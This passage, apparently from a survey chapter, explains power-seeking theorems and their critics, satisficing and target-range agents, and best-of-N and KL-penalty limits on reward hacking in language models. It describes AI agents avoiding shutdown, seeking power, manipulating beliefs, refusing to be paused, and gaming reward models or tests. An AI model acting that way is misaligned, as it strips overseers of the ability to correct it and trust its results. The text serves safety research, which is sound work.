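Suppose some version of the utility function makes the robot more likely to take the cherry than to cross the bridge. If we exchange the utilities of the cherry and the apple, the first condition implies that the robot's probabilities of choosing them also switch. The second condition implies that the robot is at least as likely to choose either the apple or the banana as to choose the apple alone, so it now favors crossing. Exchanging the utilities of the cherry and the banana has the same effect. The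 two new versions differ, because the apple is more likely than the banana in one and less likely in the other. So for every version that favors the cherry, there are two that favor crossing.

In the theorem's terms, the pair "contains two copies" of the cherry. A set *B* contains *n* copies of a set *A* if there are *n* ways to swap outcomes that each turn *A* into some part of *B* and leave the other copies alone. The swaps must leave the full set of options unchanged. When *B* contains *n* copies of *A*, at least *n* times as many versions of any utility function favor *B* as favor *A*. If survival contains 999 copies of shutdown, at least 99.9% of versions make the agent favor survival or favor neither option.

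Having more options isn't enough by itself. Suppose the robot can either take a cherry for certain or choose between two closed boxes, one with a 70% chance of an apple and a 30% chance of a banana, the other with the odds reversed. The boxes give it two options instead of one, but swapping one fruit for another never turns a certain outcome into a gamble, so neither box counts as a copy of the cherry option. If the fruits are worth 10, 9 and 0, a maximizer takes the cherry in four of the six ways to assign those values.

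### Rules that the theorem covers

Turner and Tadepalli show that the result holds for all of these ways of choosing:

- maximizing expected utility, or minimizing it;
- picking each option with a probability proportional to e^(*U*/*T*), where *U* is its expected utility and *T* is a constant that sets how random the choice is;
- drawing several options at random and keeping the best;
- satisficing, with a random choice among the options that pass;
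- quantilizing, with a uniform base distribution over the options.

They also prove a theorem for any rule whose choice probabilities depend only on expected utilities. Under such a rule, being the cherry doesn't affect a fruit's chance of selection except through its utility. If two fruits swap utilities, their chances of selection also swap, so the first condition always holds.

This covers most of the designs that replace maximizing with a milder rule for using the same scores. One is Armstrong's target band. A robot that accepts only fruits worth between 4 and 6 takes the one worth 5, which is across the bridge in four of the six versions. Capping utility at 5 makes the two better fruits equally good, so a maximizer that breaks ties at random behaves like the satisficer in the table. A rule that tosses a coin to choose between two covered rules is also covered.

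### Rules that escape

The argument for power-seeking fails to apply to a decision rule only if the rule favors some outcomes for reasons other than their expected utility. It doesn't apply to a rule that always takes the cherry, though that rule is useless for any other task. It also doesn't apply to imitating people, which favors what people usually do whatever utilities the designer supplies.

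Simon's house seller also avoids this tendency, because he takes the first acceptable offer instead of picking at random among all the acceptable ones. A robot that examines the nearest fruit first will take the cherry whenever it is worth at least 3, as it is in four of the six versions. Changing only the order of search has reversed the tendency.

A quantilizer whose base distribution comes from human behavior can also avoid the tendency to seek power, but only if *q* is large enough. Suppose people in the robot's position take the cherry 90% of the time and each of the other fruits 5% of the time.

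| *q* | Versions that favor the cherry | Evenly balanced | Versions that favor the apple or banana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

At *q* = 0.05 the human habit of staying put no longer has any effect, and the quantilizer chooses as a maximizer would.

A system also avoids the tendency to seek power if it can't carry out the plans that need power. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with *Montezuma's Revenge*, a video game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. An agent can reach far more screens by leaving the first room than by staying in it, so one that chooses which screen to end on will leave under most goals. But DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the room, whatever reward it is given. Go-Explore, from 2021, explores well enough that it can probably be directed almost anywhere in the level. Turner and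 Tadepalli speculate that better algorithms will generally be more retargetable, so this exception would disappear as systems improve.

The same distinction explains why random behavior is usually harmless. A Pac-Man agent that presses random buttons soon dies, but one that picks a random ending and steers competently toward it usually has to survive to get there. The theorem is about the second kind of agent.

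### Does counting goals predict what training produces?

The theorem compares a utility function with its permuted versions, but training does not pick among those at random. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that their results don't prove that anyone will build a power-seeking AI. The results give no cause for concern if the system shares human interests or its choices can't be retargeted, and they matter less if a new goal changes only the system's immediate actions and not where it ends up. The paper adds that a system trained on a reward may not end up trying to maximize it.

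Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to bring training into the argument. They consider all the goals that would have produced the behavior seen in training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin is always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" fit equally well. An agent that has learned to reach the end ignores a coin placed elsewhere. Training does not constrain the values a goal assigns to situations it never included, so swapping the values of two such situations gives another goal that fits the training just as well.

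The agent then faces a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. It can earn the reward for shutting down only once, but it can return to some other states repeatedly. If a goal favors shutdown, the shutdown state must be worth more than any of those states. Swapping its value with that of a state the agent can revisit gives a goal that favors carrying on. With *n* such states, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead the agent to avoid shutdown or to have no preference.

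Krakovna and Kramar state that their proof assumes the agent learns a goal, acts optimally on it and cares a great deal about the future. They also assume that rewards are never negative, which matters because an agent that expects repeated penalties has a reason to shut down. The most important assumption is that training picks at random among the goals consistent with the training rewards.

In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) rejects that kind of step and, in a footnote, describes both power-seeking papers as "irrelevant counting arguments". The essay uses an example from Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, in which a neural network is trained to add four-digit numbers. Of the functions that fit the training examples, far more fail on new sums than add correctly. Counting functions would therefore lead us to expect the network to fail, but in practice networks learn to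 add. Training favors some solutions over others, so the number of possible solutions is a poor guide to which one it finds.

This is a strong objection to predicting a system's goals by counting. It doesn't show that training favors safe goals, nor does Turner claim it does. Turner mainly disputes the idea that ordinary training of language models would produce systems that secretly plot against their developers, and leaves aside systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous. When a commenter described long training that rewards a system for achieving outcomes, Turner agreed that this could be dangerous: "You train for agency, you might well get agency." This exception is broad now that companies build AI agents to carry out long tasks.

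### Thorstad's critique

The philosopher David Thorstad objects that even a sound theorem would not be enough to support the fear of catastrophe. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) separates three claims: that power may help with many goals, that agents may therefore pursue it, and that they may pursue it so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. Only the third claim supports the fear, and it doesn't follow from the other two. Money would help with many of Thorstad's own goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of being caught, because other things matter to Thorstad too.

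Thorstad mainly criticizes the 2021 theorem, which is about optimal agents. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024), an earlier version of the argument, treats the 2022 theorem similarly, because it supports the claim that agents keep their options open and avoid shutdown, which is far weaker than the claim that they take control from people. An agent that wants to save whales also does better with more options. Turner and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that optimal agents would gather resources at the expense of others, but gave little argument for it. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that disempowering people could even reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer others to deal with.

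Thorstad also objects to counting states, using a case called Dreamland. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can move among but never leave. In each one, the agent does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the 2021 theorem implies that most goals favor going there, so designers could remove the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. If that seems absurd because any sensible agent would see little difference between the sheep-counting states, then the number of states is not a good guide to what an agent would do.

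A defender could reply that the outcomes power makes possible differ in ways that usually matter for achieving a goal, while different ways of counting sheep do not. That seems right, but it relies on an assumption about which goals are likely, and the theorem was supposed to hold without such an assumption.

The remaining objection is that an agent's training affects which values it is likely to have, so counting possible harmful values doesn't show how likely they are. Someone who would help an old lady across the street could have had the opposite values and robbed her. Listing further crimes, such as blackmail and murder, adds more permutations of this person's values that favor harm, but doesn't make the person any more likely to commit a crime. Thorstad argues that the same is broadly true of a capable AI with reasonable training. As evidence that current models have some moral understanding,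 Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up research. It refused and gave sensible reasons. This is better evidence of what the model understands than of what it would do under pressure to score well, and coding agents already exploit tests in ways their users plainly don't want.

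Tarsney takes a position between Turner's and Thorstad's. Using a more general model than Turner's, Tarsney finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But we often can't rank an agent's options by power without knowing what the agent wants, which makes the claim less useful for prediction. It supports firmer predictions about an agent with a good chance of near-total power. Tarsney's model assumes that agents maximize expected utility, so it doesn't show whether satisficers would seek power.

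### When the count enters the decision

These objections weaken the case that AI systems will have dangerous goals, but they don't make a satisficer safer than a maximizer with the same goal. Training that gives a system decent values makes either design safer. If training fails to do that, a threshold, a target band, or a uniform quantilizer won't bias the system toward modest plans.

One of Thorstad's points is weaker against satisficers. The number of possible crimes doesn't affect what someone does if they always take the best option, but it does affect what an agent is likely to do if it picks at random among all acceptable options. Suppose 1,000 plans meet a satisficer's threshold, and 990 of them involve taking over other people's computers, a harm that its proxy objective doesn't count. The satisficer takes over the computers 99% of the time. A maximizer with the same proxy might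 or might not, depending on which plan scores highest. This calculation uses one fixed utility function, so it needs no assumption about which goals training produces.

The chance of a takeover depends on how the designer divides up the plans, and Dreamland also depended on such a division. If the designer describes each of the ten modest plans in 99 slightly different ways, the chance of a takeover falls to one half. A random choice among plans is undefined until someone specifies the probabilities, and those probabilities then determine much of what the threshold was supposed to determine. If the proxy already scores takeovers below the threshold, the number of takeover plans makes no difference, but then the designer has managed to make the goal account for the harm.

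A designer who can't do that needs to build in a preference for ordinary plans, which makes the system less flexible. People want general-purpose AI because they can use it for many different tasks, including tasks nobody has done before, and a strong preference for familiar behavior makes a system harder to use this way.

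## Agents that aim for a target range

Another way to favor modest plans is to give a system a target range and let it choose cautiously among the plans whose results fall within it. Jobst Heitzig, a mathematician at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, has worked on such designs since 2023 and leads SatisfIA, a project that develops AI agents with no objective function to maximize.

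In *My lab's small AI safety agenda*, Heitzig argues that no powerful AI should optimize for any objective. Heitzig's reasons are that nobody can define human welfare precisely enough to make it a machine's goal, since welfare theorists have disagreed about it for centuries, and that a powerful agent optimizing for anything else could do enormous damage. Heitzig considers avoiding optimization necessary for safety but not sufficient.

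One commenter objected that any coherent agent maximizes some utility function. Heitzig replied that an observer can always construct such a function afterwards, for example by assigning 1 to whatever the agent did and 0 to everything else. But the agent didn't choose its action by searching for that function's maximum, which is the process Heitzig worries about.

### A target instead of a score

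*Aspiration-based designs 2. Formal framework, basic algorithm* describes the project's basic algorithm. The user sets a target for a measurable quantity, such as a household's stock of apples, and the agent must make the expected total equal to that target. The algorithm doesn't assume that more is better. Unlike a satisficer, an agent with a target of three apples would not accept three thousand.

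An agent can easily hit a target on average by causing terrible outcomes. Suppose a user asks an agent to restore the pre-industrial climate, as measured by average global temperature. The agent could choose at random between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, with the odds set so that the average temperature matches the target. Armstrong's target band had the same weakness, since it allowed a mixture of extreme policies.

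The algorithm tries to avoid extremes by giving the agent a new target at every step.

1. For each available action, the agent works out the lowest and highest expected totals it could still reach after taking it.
2. It gives each action its own target. This is the current target if that lies within the action's limits, and otherwise the nearest limit.
3. It picks one action whose own target is at or below the current target, and one whose own target is at or above it.
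4. It chooses between the two at random, with odds that make the average equal the current target.
5. It takes the action and observes the result.
6. It sets a new target. If the action's own target was a quarter of the way between that action's limits, the new target is a quarter of the way between the lowest and highest totals the agent can now reach.

### Shopping for apples

In the project's example, a household robot can walk to the market, take a bus that arrives before closing time two times out of three, or stay at home. At the market it buys one or two packs of three apples.

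| Action | Lowest expected total | Highest expected total | Own target when the user asks for 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Take the bus | 2 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the robot's two candidates are walking and staying at home, it walks with probability 5/6 and buys one pack, for an average of 5/6 × 3 = 2.5. If its candidates are the bus and staying at home, it always takes the bus, because the target for taking the bus already matches the user's. That target is a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so if the robot reaches the market, its new target is a quarter of the way from 3 to 6, or 3.75, and it buys a second pack with probability 1/4. The average is again 2/3 × 3.75 = 2.5.

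A target range gives an agent more choice than a single number. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) lets the agent move the range at each step and shrink it if it no longer fits within the achievable limits. Suppose the user asks for 2.5 to 3.5 apples and the robot takes the bus. The middle of the range, 3, is halfway between the lowest and highest averages the robot can get by taking the bus, so the new range at the market is centered halfway between the limits there, at 4.5, and runs from 4 to 5. The robot can then buy the second pack with any probability from 1/3 to 2/3. If the bus is late, the range shrinks to the single value 0. The overall average therefore lies between 2/3 × 4 = 2.67 and 2/3 × 5 = 3.33, within the range the user asked for.

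Both versions provably meet the goal on average if the agent's model of the world is correct and the goal was achievable at the start. A single trip can still miss, as when a robot with a target of 2.5 apples comes home with 0, 3 or 6. Meeting the goal on average is fine for weekly shopping, because a household can correct for a miss by asking for more or less the next week. It is a poor guarantee for something that happens only once, such as changing the climate.

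The algorithm can still produce extreme behavior. When the current target is outside an action's limits, the agent aims for the nearest limit and from then on acts exactly like a maximizer or a minimizer. For example, the robot that walks to the market with a target of 3 buys as few apples as it can. One remedy is to calculate the limits from two moderate policies instead of the most extreme ones. Another is to keep the target's relative position for every action, but this makes the results erratic. A robot that aims to buy one apple over two days, and can buy at most one a day, would toss a coin each day to decide whether to buy. It would end up with no apples a quarter of the time and two apples a quarter of the time, even though it could have bought exactly one every time.

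Dima and colleagues also let the user set goals for several quantities at once, such as ten pieces of fruit at no more than one euro each, or a high chance of one event and a low chance of another. The combinations an agent can achieve form a complicated shape, which the algorithm approximates with a simpler one. For two quantities, the simpler shape is a triangle whose corners are the results of three fixed policies. The computation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions in the world model, so the algorithm suits small models much better than a detailed model of the real world.

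### Choosing within the range

A maximizer usually has only one best plan, but many plans can satisfy a range. Dima and colleagues propose using this freedom to make the agent safer. The agent could favor actions that keep the total from varying much, actions that resemble a default policy learned from people, or actions that keep its "disordering potential" low. This potential measures how unpredictable the agent could make the world if it tried or if it malfunctioned. In a world without chance, it is the logarithm of the number of action sequences open to the agent, so a robot with two decisions left and four options each time has a potential of log 16. Keeping the potential low steers the agent away from positions of great power. Turner and Tadepalli's power-seeking theorem covers agents that choose at random within the range, so it might not apply to an agent with preferences like these.

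If an agent pursues such a criterion as hard as possible, the original problem returns, because the criterion becomes a new proxy objective. Disordering potential also counts unpredictability caused by other people, so an agent that strictly minimized it might prefer a world in which people had fewer choices. Even a criterion that seems sensible can produce the extremes it was meant to prevent. Suppose a robot has seven days to pick 14 apples and can pick at most six a day. If it picks as few as it can each day while still being able to reach 14, it does nothing for four days, picks two apples on the fifth, and has to work at full capacity on the last two.

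Dima and colleagues therefore advise against letting the criteria fully determine the choice. Their agent gives each action a penalty and chooses it with a probability proportional to e^(−β × penalty), where β sets how much the penalties matter. If one action has a penalty of 1 and another a penalty of 3, the agent favors the first by 1.2 to 1 when β is 0.1, by 7.4 to 1 when β is 1, and by almost 500 million to 1 when β is 10. Choosing β is much like choosing *q* for a quantilizer, because a low β gives little protection and a high β makes the agent an optimizer of criteria that may be wrong.

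They also argue that randomness is a safety measure, since a random action is unlikely to be harmful in some special way. As with a satisficer that chooses at random, this works only if most of the acceptable plans are harmless or one of the criteria penalizes the harmful ones.

### Learning to hit a target

The planning algorithm needs a model of the world. Clément Dumas, an intern supervised by Heitzig, tried to build agents that learn from experience instead. *Satisficing Reinforcement learning* (Dumas, 2023) adapts Q-learning, a standard method in which an agent estimates the total reward each action will lead to.

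The simplest version aims at each step for a fixed point λ between the worst action (λ = 0) and the best (λ = 1). But λ doesn't reliably predict the final total. In one small environment with a maximum total of 20, the expected total is 20λ², so an agent with λ = 0.5 averages 5 instead of 10.

A second version subtracts each reward from the target when the agent receives it. Suppose the target is 10 and the first reward is equally likely to be 15 or 1. After a reward of 1, the agent can collect 9 more and finish on target. After a reward of 15, it has no way to lose the extra 5. Its total therefore averages 12.5.

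Adjusting the target to what is still achievable, as the planning algorithm does, solves this in theory. But it requires accurate estimates, whereas a maximizer only has to rank the actions correctly. Suppose two actions are worth 10 and 20, but the agent estimates them at 1 and 2. A maximizer still picks the better action. An agent with a target of 12 expects both to fall short, so it also picks the better action and overshoots. *Aspiration-based Q-learning* reports a similar problem. Early in training, the estimates were too low, so the agents chose maximizing actions whatever their target. Later they learned to compensate by avoiding reward toward the end of each attempt.

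The results were promising in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. They were worse in a simulated boat race and in an empty room that the agent had to cross. A later variant, which learned its upper and lower limits separately, improved with longer training in the bandit problem and the boat race but still did poorly in the empty room. Dumas concluded that the method wasn't yet stable enough to replace ordinary Q-learning.

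Heitzig then switched to planning with a given model, which, according to *Aspiration-based designs 1. Informal introduction*, "worked much better". The switch also made the project less applicable to today's leading AI systems, because Heitzig's agents have a separate world model and hardwired decision rules, while those systems are trained networks whose decision rules nobody wrote down. The experiments suggest that errors in a learning agent's estimates can lead it to maximize even when its target is modest.

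### Thresholds that adjust themselves

Other researchers in reinforcement learning use "satisficing" for agents that look for an action above a threshold. Dumas points out that some of this work uses the threshold to maximize reward, which SatisfIA is meant to avoid.

In *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting*, the agent keeps switching between actions when none reaches its threshold. It uses the threshold as its initial estimate of every action's value. If an action has had 10% of the trials and averaged 0.2, and the threshold is 0.6, the agent values it at 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.56. If the agent stops trying that action, the action's share of trials falls and the agent's estimate of its value drifts back toward 0.6.

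The paper's "optimal" threshold is halfway between the average rewards of the best and second-best actions, so only the best action passes. A designer who could set this threshold would already know roughly how good the best action is. The researchers ran 1,000 simulations with eight actions and a threshold of 1.0, which was out of reach. With a fixed threshold, the agent's losses relative to the best action grew at a steady rate. An agent that lowered its threshold in response to evidence lost less.

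This adjustment never raises the threshold above its starting level, so it avoids the upward drift in Simon's model. But if no action can meet the threshold, the adjustment lowers it, as evidence accumulates, only to about the average reward of the best action found so far. The agent therefore ends up looking for the best action. This is a success by the paper's measure, loss relative to the best action, but it doesn't help a designer who wants the agent to stop once the result is good enough.

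### When goals conflict

The economist Reinhard Selten developed a theory of how people adjust several aspiration levels at once without combining them into a single measure of utility. In *Resolving Multi-Goal Trade-Offs in Single-Pass Decision Models*, Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues (2026) build this theory into a small AI model that approves or rejects actions proposed by other software.

Suppose an agent is responding to an attack on a company's server. An emergency fix scores 4 for speed and 1 for security, while isolating the server scores 2 for speed and 4 for security. The agent wants at least 3 on both, so neither option is acceptable. In Selten's theory, the agent has a "retreat variable", the goal whose requirement it lowers first. If this is speed, the agent lowers its speed requirement to 2 and isolates the server. If it is security, the agent lowers its security requirement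 to 1 and applies the fix.

Once an option is acceptable, the agent raises its requirements again, starting with the most urgent goal it can still improve, until no option would meet a higher requirement. For instance, after lowering its speed requirement to 2, it would raise its security requirement from 3 to 4 and stop. The rule needs no exchange rate between speed and security. But it makes the agent keep improving on an acceptable option until any option that did better on one goal would do worse on another.

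Selten's original rule also has no lower limit, so an agent offered only destructive options will eventually accept one. Hegelich and colleagues add a lower limit for each goal and have the agent refuse all the options if each one falls below at least one of these limits. They name the refusal after Bartleby, the clerk in Herman Melville's story who "would prefer not to".

Their model refused in all 80 tests where every option was destructive. A simpler model with an added option to refuse did the same, but it couldn't respond to changes in the priorities or floors. Their model also refused in 23 of 80 tests where a safe option was available. Across all 352 security tests, it scored 83%, compared with 78% for a similar model that had the priorities written into its prompt. On another set of 200 tests, the model with the prompt scored higher, 85.5% to 81.5%. The floors depend on the model's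 own estimates of how each option scores, so an option that breaks a floor can still pass if the model overrates it.

### Who sets the range

In SatisfIA's designs, the user sets the range, and in the model by Hegelich and colleagues, the operator supplies a table of starting levels, priorities and floors. Selten's theory doesn't specify where the starting levels come from. A range is easier to state than a full account of human welfare, but like any other proxy objective, it leaves out other things people care about, just as a request for three apples doesn't rule out stealing them.

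A critic of *My lab's small AI safety agenda* argued that the real danger is a competent agent whose goals don't match ours, whether or not it maximizes. The critic considered a world that is 10% paperclips and otherwise full of things nobody wants no better than one made entirely of paperclips. Heitzig answered that people might survive an agent that turned a tenth of the world into paperclips, but not one that turned all of it. This answer supports limited goals only if the agent leaves the other nine-tenths alone.

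The user also has to avoid asking for certainty, because that would bring back the endless checking in the pink-car example. In Heitzig's designs, the user therefore names a probability of success well below 100%. As an odd side effect, if the target range is 90% to 95% and the ordinary plan works 99% of the time, the agent has to add some chance of failure.

An unreachable target is more dangerous. If the household asks for ten apples and the market sells the robot at most six, the guarantee no longer applies. A robot that gets as close as it can becomes a maximizer. Here that means buying two packs, but an agent with more options might use everything it could get. Lowering the target step by step until some plan meets it has much the same result. It is safer to refuse and ask the user for another target. A floor makes Hegelich and colleagues' model do this.

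### From target ranges to human power

The last post Heitzig lists in the series on target ranges is from July 2024. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), by Heitzig and Ram Potham, proposes a different kind of agent, which "softly" maximizes a measure of people's power, meaning their ability to achieve a wide variety of goals. This is a considerable change from Heitzig's earlier agenda, whose first rule was never to optimize for any metric. Soft maximization limits how strongly the agent optimizes the measure, but a higher value again counts as better.

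After an experiment in a small grid world, Heitzig and Potham judged that such systems might be a safe and still very useful alternative to maximizing an ordinary reward. They also expect some unwelcome behavior from the agent, which might manipulate people's beliefs, sometimes refuse to let people pause or destroy it, or shift power from some people to others. To keep people from depending on the agent too much, designers could make it assume a small chance that it will later start minimizing human power.

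*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) keeps the objective and repeats the warnings, but presents its predictions about the agent's behavior as hypotheses. The 2025 paper called for tests in large, safety-critical settings with real people, and grid-world tests can't replace those.

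## Limits on optimization in trained language models

Developers of language models already limit optimization in practice, whereas Heitzig's target-range designs have run mostly in small simulated worlds. A language model assigns some probability to every possible answer to a prompt, so it can serve as a base distribution. Developers pair it with a reward model, a second network whose scores for answers serve as the proxy objective. Optimizing too hard for high scores often makes the answers worse, so developers limit how far the scores can move the language model from its ordinary behavior.

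### Best-of-N

Best-of-N draws N answers from the model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Of the three answers in the earlier Goodhart's law example, answer C makes up 2% of ordinary answers and has the highest proxy score but the lowest true quality. As N grows, best-of-N becomes more likely to draw C and therefore to select it.

| N | Chance of C | Average proxy score | Average true quality |
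|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 10 | 18% | 0.624 | 0.808 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The proxy score keeps rising with more draws, but true quality peaks at four. With 19 or more draws, the system would do better to return the first answer it drew.

Best-of-N returns one of N answers drawn from the base model, and the chance that a given answer appears among them is at most N times its chance in a single draw. Expected hidden cost is therefore at most N times the base model's, the same limit as for a quantilizer with *q* = 1/N. This limit holds for any rule for choosing among the N answers. Under the same limit, a quantilizer's answers have slightly higher proxy scores on average. With N = 100, best-of-N returns an answer at the 99.0th percentile of proxy score on average, and a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01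 returns one at the 99.5th.

The guarantee is relative to the model that supplies the draws. If earlier training has taught a model to cheat in a tenth of its answers, and the cheating answers score best, best-of-10 sampling will select a cheating answer about 65% of the time.

Researchers usually describe the distance from the base model by the KL divergence, which is

KL(π‖*D*) = Σ π(*y*) ln(π(*y*)/*D*(*y*)).

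Here *D*(*y*) is the probability of answer *y* under the base model, π(*y*) is its probability under the new system, and the sum runs over all answers. The result is in nats. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the established limit for best-of-N, which is ln N − (N − 1)/N. For N = 100 this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats. The limit grows slowly with N. Going from 100 draws to 1,000 adds only 2.3 nats, although it multiplies the limit on hidden cost by ten.

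### The KL penalty

Developers can also train the model itself to score well. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first train a reward model on people's choices between pairs of answers and then adjust the language model to earn a high reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, give the standard objective, which is to maximize

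average reward − β × KL(π‖*D*).

The number β sets the price of moving away from the base model. The best solution has a simple form:

π(*y*) = *D*(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*,

where *r*(*y*) is the reward for answer *y*, and *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each answer keeps its ordinary probability, multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its score.

In the example with three answers, the system picks A 89% of the time when β = 0.05, and average quality is 0.857, slightly better than best-of-N achieves with any number of draws. When β = 0.005, the system picks C 69% of the time and average quality falls to 0.555. A developer who can see only the proxy scores has as much trouble choosing β as choosing *q* or N.

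### Why a small average change can be dangerous

Quantilizers and best-of-N sampling both limit the ratio of any answer's new probability to its old one. KL divergence is an average of the logarithm of that ratio, so it can stay low even when one rare answer becomes far more likely.

Suppose a base model takes some destructive action one time in a billion, and a second system takes it 1% of the time but otherwise behaves identically. The action is now ten million times as likely, so the expected hidden harm may be up to ten million times as high. Yet because behavior is unchanged 99% of the time, the second system's KL divergence from the base model is only about 0.15 nats, far less than the 3.6 nats that best-of-100 sampling can reach.

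Whether training has any reason to produce such a system depends on how often the reward model makes very large errors. Moving a small probability *p* onto answers whose base probability is *b* costs about *p* × ln(*p*/*b*) nats. If the chance of an undeserved score of at least *s* falls only as 1/*s*², the errors have a heavy tail, and extreme scores become cheap:

| Plan | Gain in average score | KL divergence |
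|---|---|---|
| Score 1 million, one time in 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.02 |
| Score 100 million, one time in 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.003 |

The second plan gains ten times as much and costs less. However large β is, some plan of this kind is worth its penalty. With a thin tail, where the chance of a score of *s* falls as e^(−*s*), the first plan would cost about 1,000 nats. Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and Adrià Garriga-Alonso drew attention to this weakness in 2024, in a paper that Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, cite as showing that RLHF can still lead to reward hacking when errors are heavy-tailed. (Reward hacking means earning a high proxy score without doing what the designer wanted.)

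The argument needs scores with no upper limit. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the solution above makes no answer more than e^(1/β) times as likely as before. That limit is about 22,000 for β = 0.1, but for β = 0.01 it has 44 digits, which is too large to offer practical protection. Best-of-N can also pick an answer whose high score comes from a huge scoring error, but it still multiplies the expected hidden cost by at most N.

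### Finding the best amount of selection

Khalaf and colleagues proved that, for a class of methods that includes best-of-N, average true reward changes direction at most once as a system selects harder for a proxy. It may rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. Because steady improvement is one of the four patterns, the result does not prove that reward hacking is inevitable, although they present it as doing so. Wahi gives the simple example of a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so drawing more of them does no harm.

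A developer can find a single turning point with HedgeTune, a method that Khalaf and colleagues propose. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true scores and solves for the setting at which further selection stops helping. That setting can be N, or it can be λ in a softer version of best-of-N that picks among the draws at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). A low λ makes the draws nearly equally likely to be picked, and a high λ gives nearly the same result as ordinary best-of-N.

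They first tested this on 60,000 answers that a 1.4-billion-parameter model gave to a single prompt. They treated the proxy as accurate except among the top-scoring answers, where they made the true score fall as the proxy score rose. Even when this affected only the top 5% of answers, the tuned soft version earned about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-N at around 50 or more draws.

In a second experiment, closer to practice, the researchers trained small reward models as proxies on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons, sometimes with 25% label noise, and used an established reward model as the standard for true quality. Each prompt had 12,600 answers to choose from. Tuning stopped the selection near the peak in runs where true quality rose and then fell, and the best setting was to ignore the proxy in runs where it always worked against true quality.

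### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

Another way to handle errors in the reward model is to lower its scores for unusual answers. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers. The network predicts badly when an answer is unlike those it trained on. They therefore subtract a multiple of the network's error from the reward model's score, a correction they call "caution", and keep the answer with the highest corrected score.

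They sampled N answers to each problem, up to 512, from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, and measured how often the selected answer was correct. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, then the accuracy at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
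| MATH-500, harder mathematics | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard, varied reasoning | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On school mathematics problems (GSM8K), the correction removes most of the decline and raises the peak. On the two harder tests, results are best when the most familiar-looking answer is chosen without using the reward model. On BigBench-Hard, the reward model is so misleading that its highest-scoring answer out of 512 is correct less than 2% of the time. The caution network was trained only on GSM8K, so its advantage on the other tests is encouraging.

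One example suggests how the correction works. The reward model ranked a long, wrong answer above 99.8% of the others, but that answer ignored the required format, and the correction moved it close to the bottom. Familiarity helped here because correct answers usually followed the format. It would help less on a problem whose best solution looks strange. The system also still maximizes the corrected score, so a badly wrong answer that looks ordinary can get through. But because the system chooses among N draws, its hidden cost stays within the same N-fold limit.

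A developer can also dilute a faulty score by combining it with others. In *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026) add up weighted scores from several models and fit the weights on 200 problems with known answers. A weight can be negative, which is useful if a model is wrong more often than chance. In a test on multiple-choice science questions with pictures, they paired a vision model with an artificial reward model and varied the reward model's accuracy. Below about 40% accuracy, roughly the rate of random guessing, the fitted weight turned negative, so a high score from the reward model counted against an answer.

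They also pooled four small language models on GSM8K and averaged the accuracy over 20 to 200 draws.

| Model that wrote the answers | One ordinary answer | Best result from plain best-of-N | Pooled scores, highest wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 59.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 63.2% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 75.5% | 76.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.5% | 84.3% |

Pooling helped the three weaker models a little but didn't help the strongest one. Part of the weaker models' gain came from having Phi-3.5-mini judge their answers. Pooling works best when the models make different mistakes, because it can't remove an error they share.

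HedgeTune and pooling both need a sample of true scores. Such a sample is easy to get for school mathematics, but needing one is a serious restriction if the worry is a rare disaster, because a failure that occurs once in 10,000 answers has a 98% chance of not appearing in a sample of 200.

### Helpfulness with a threshold for harmlessness

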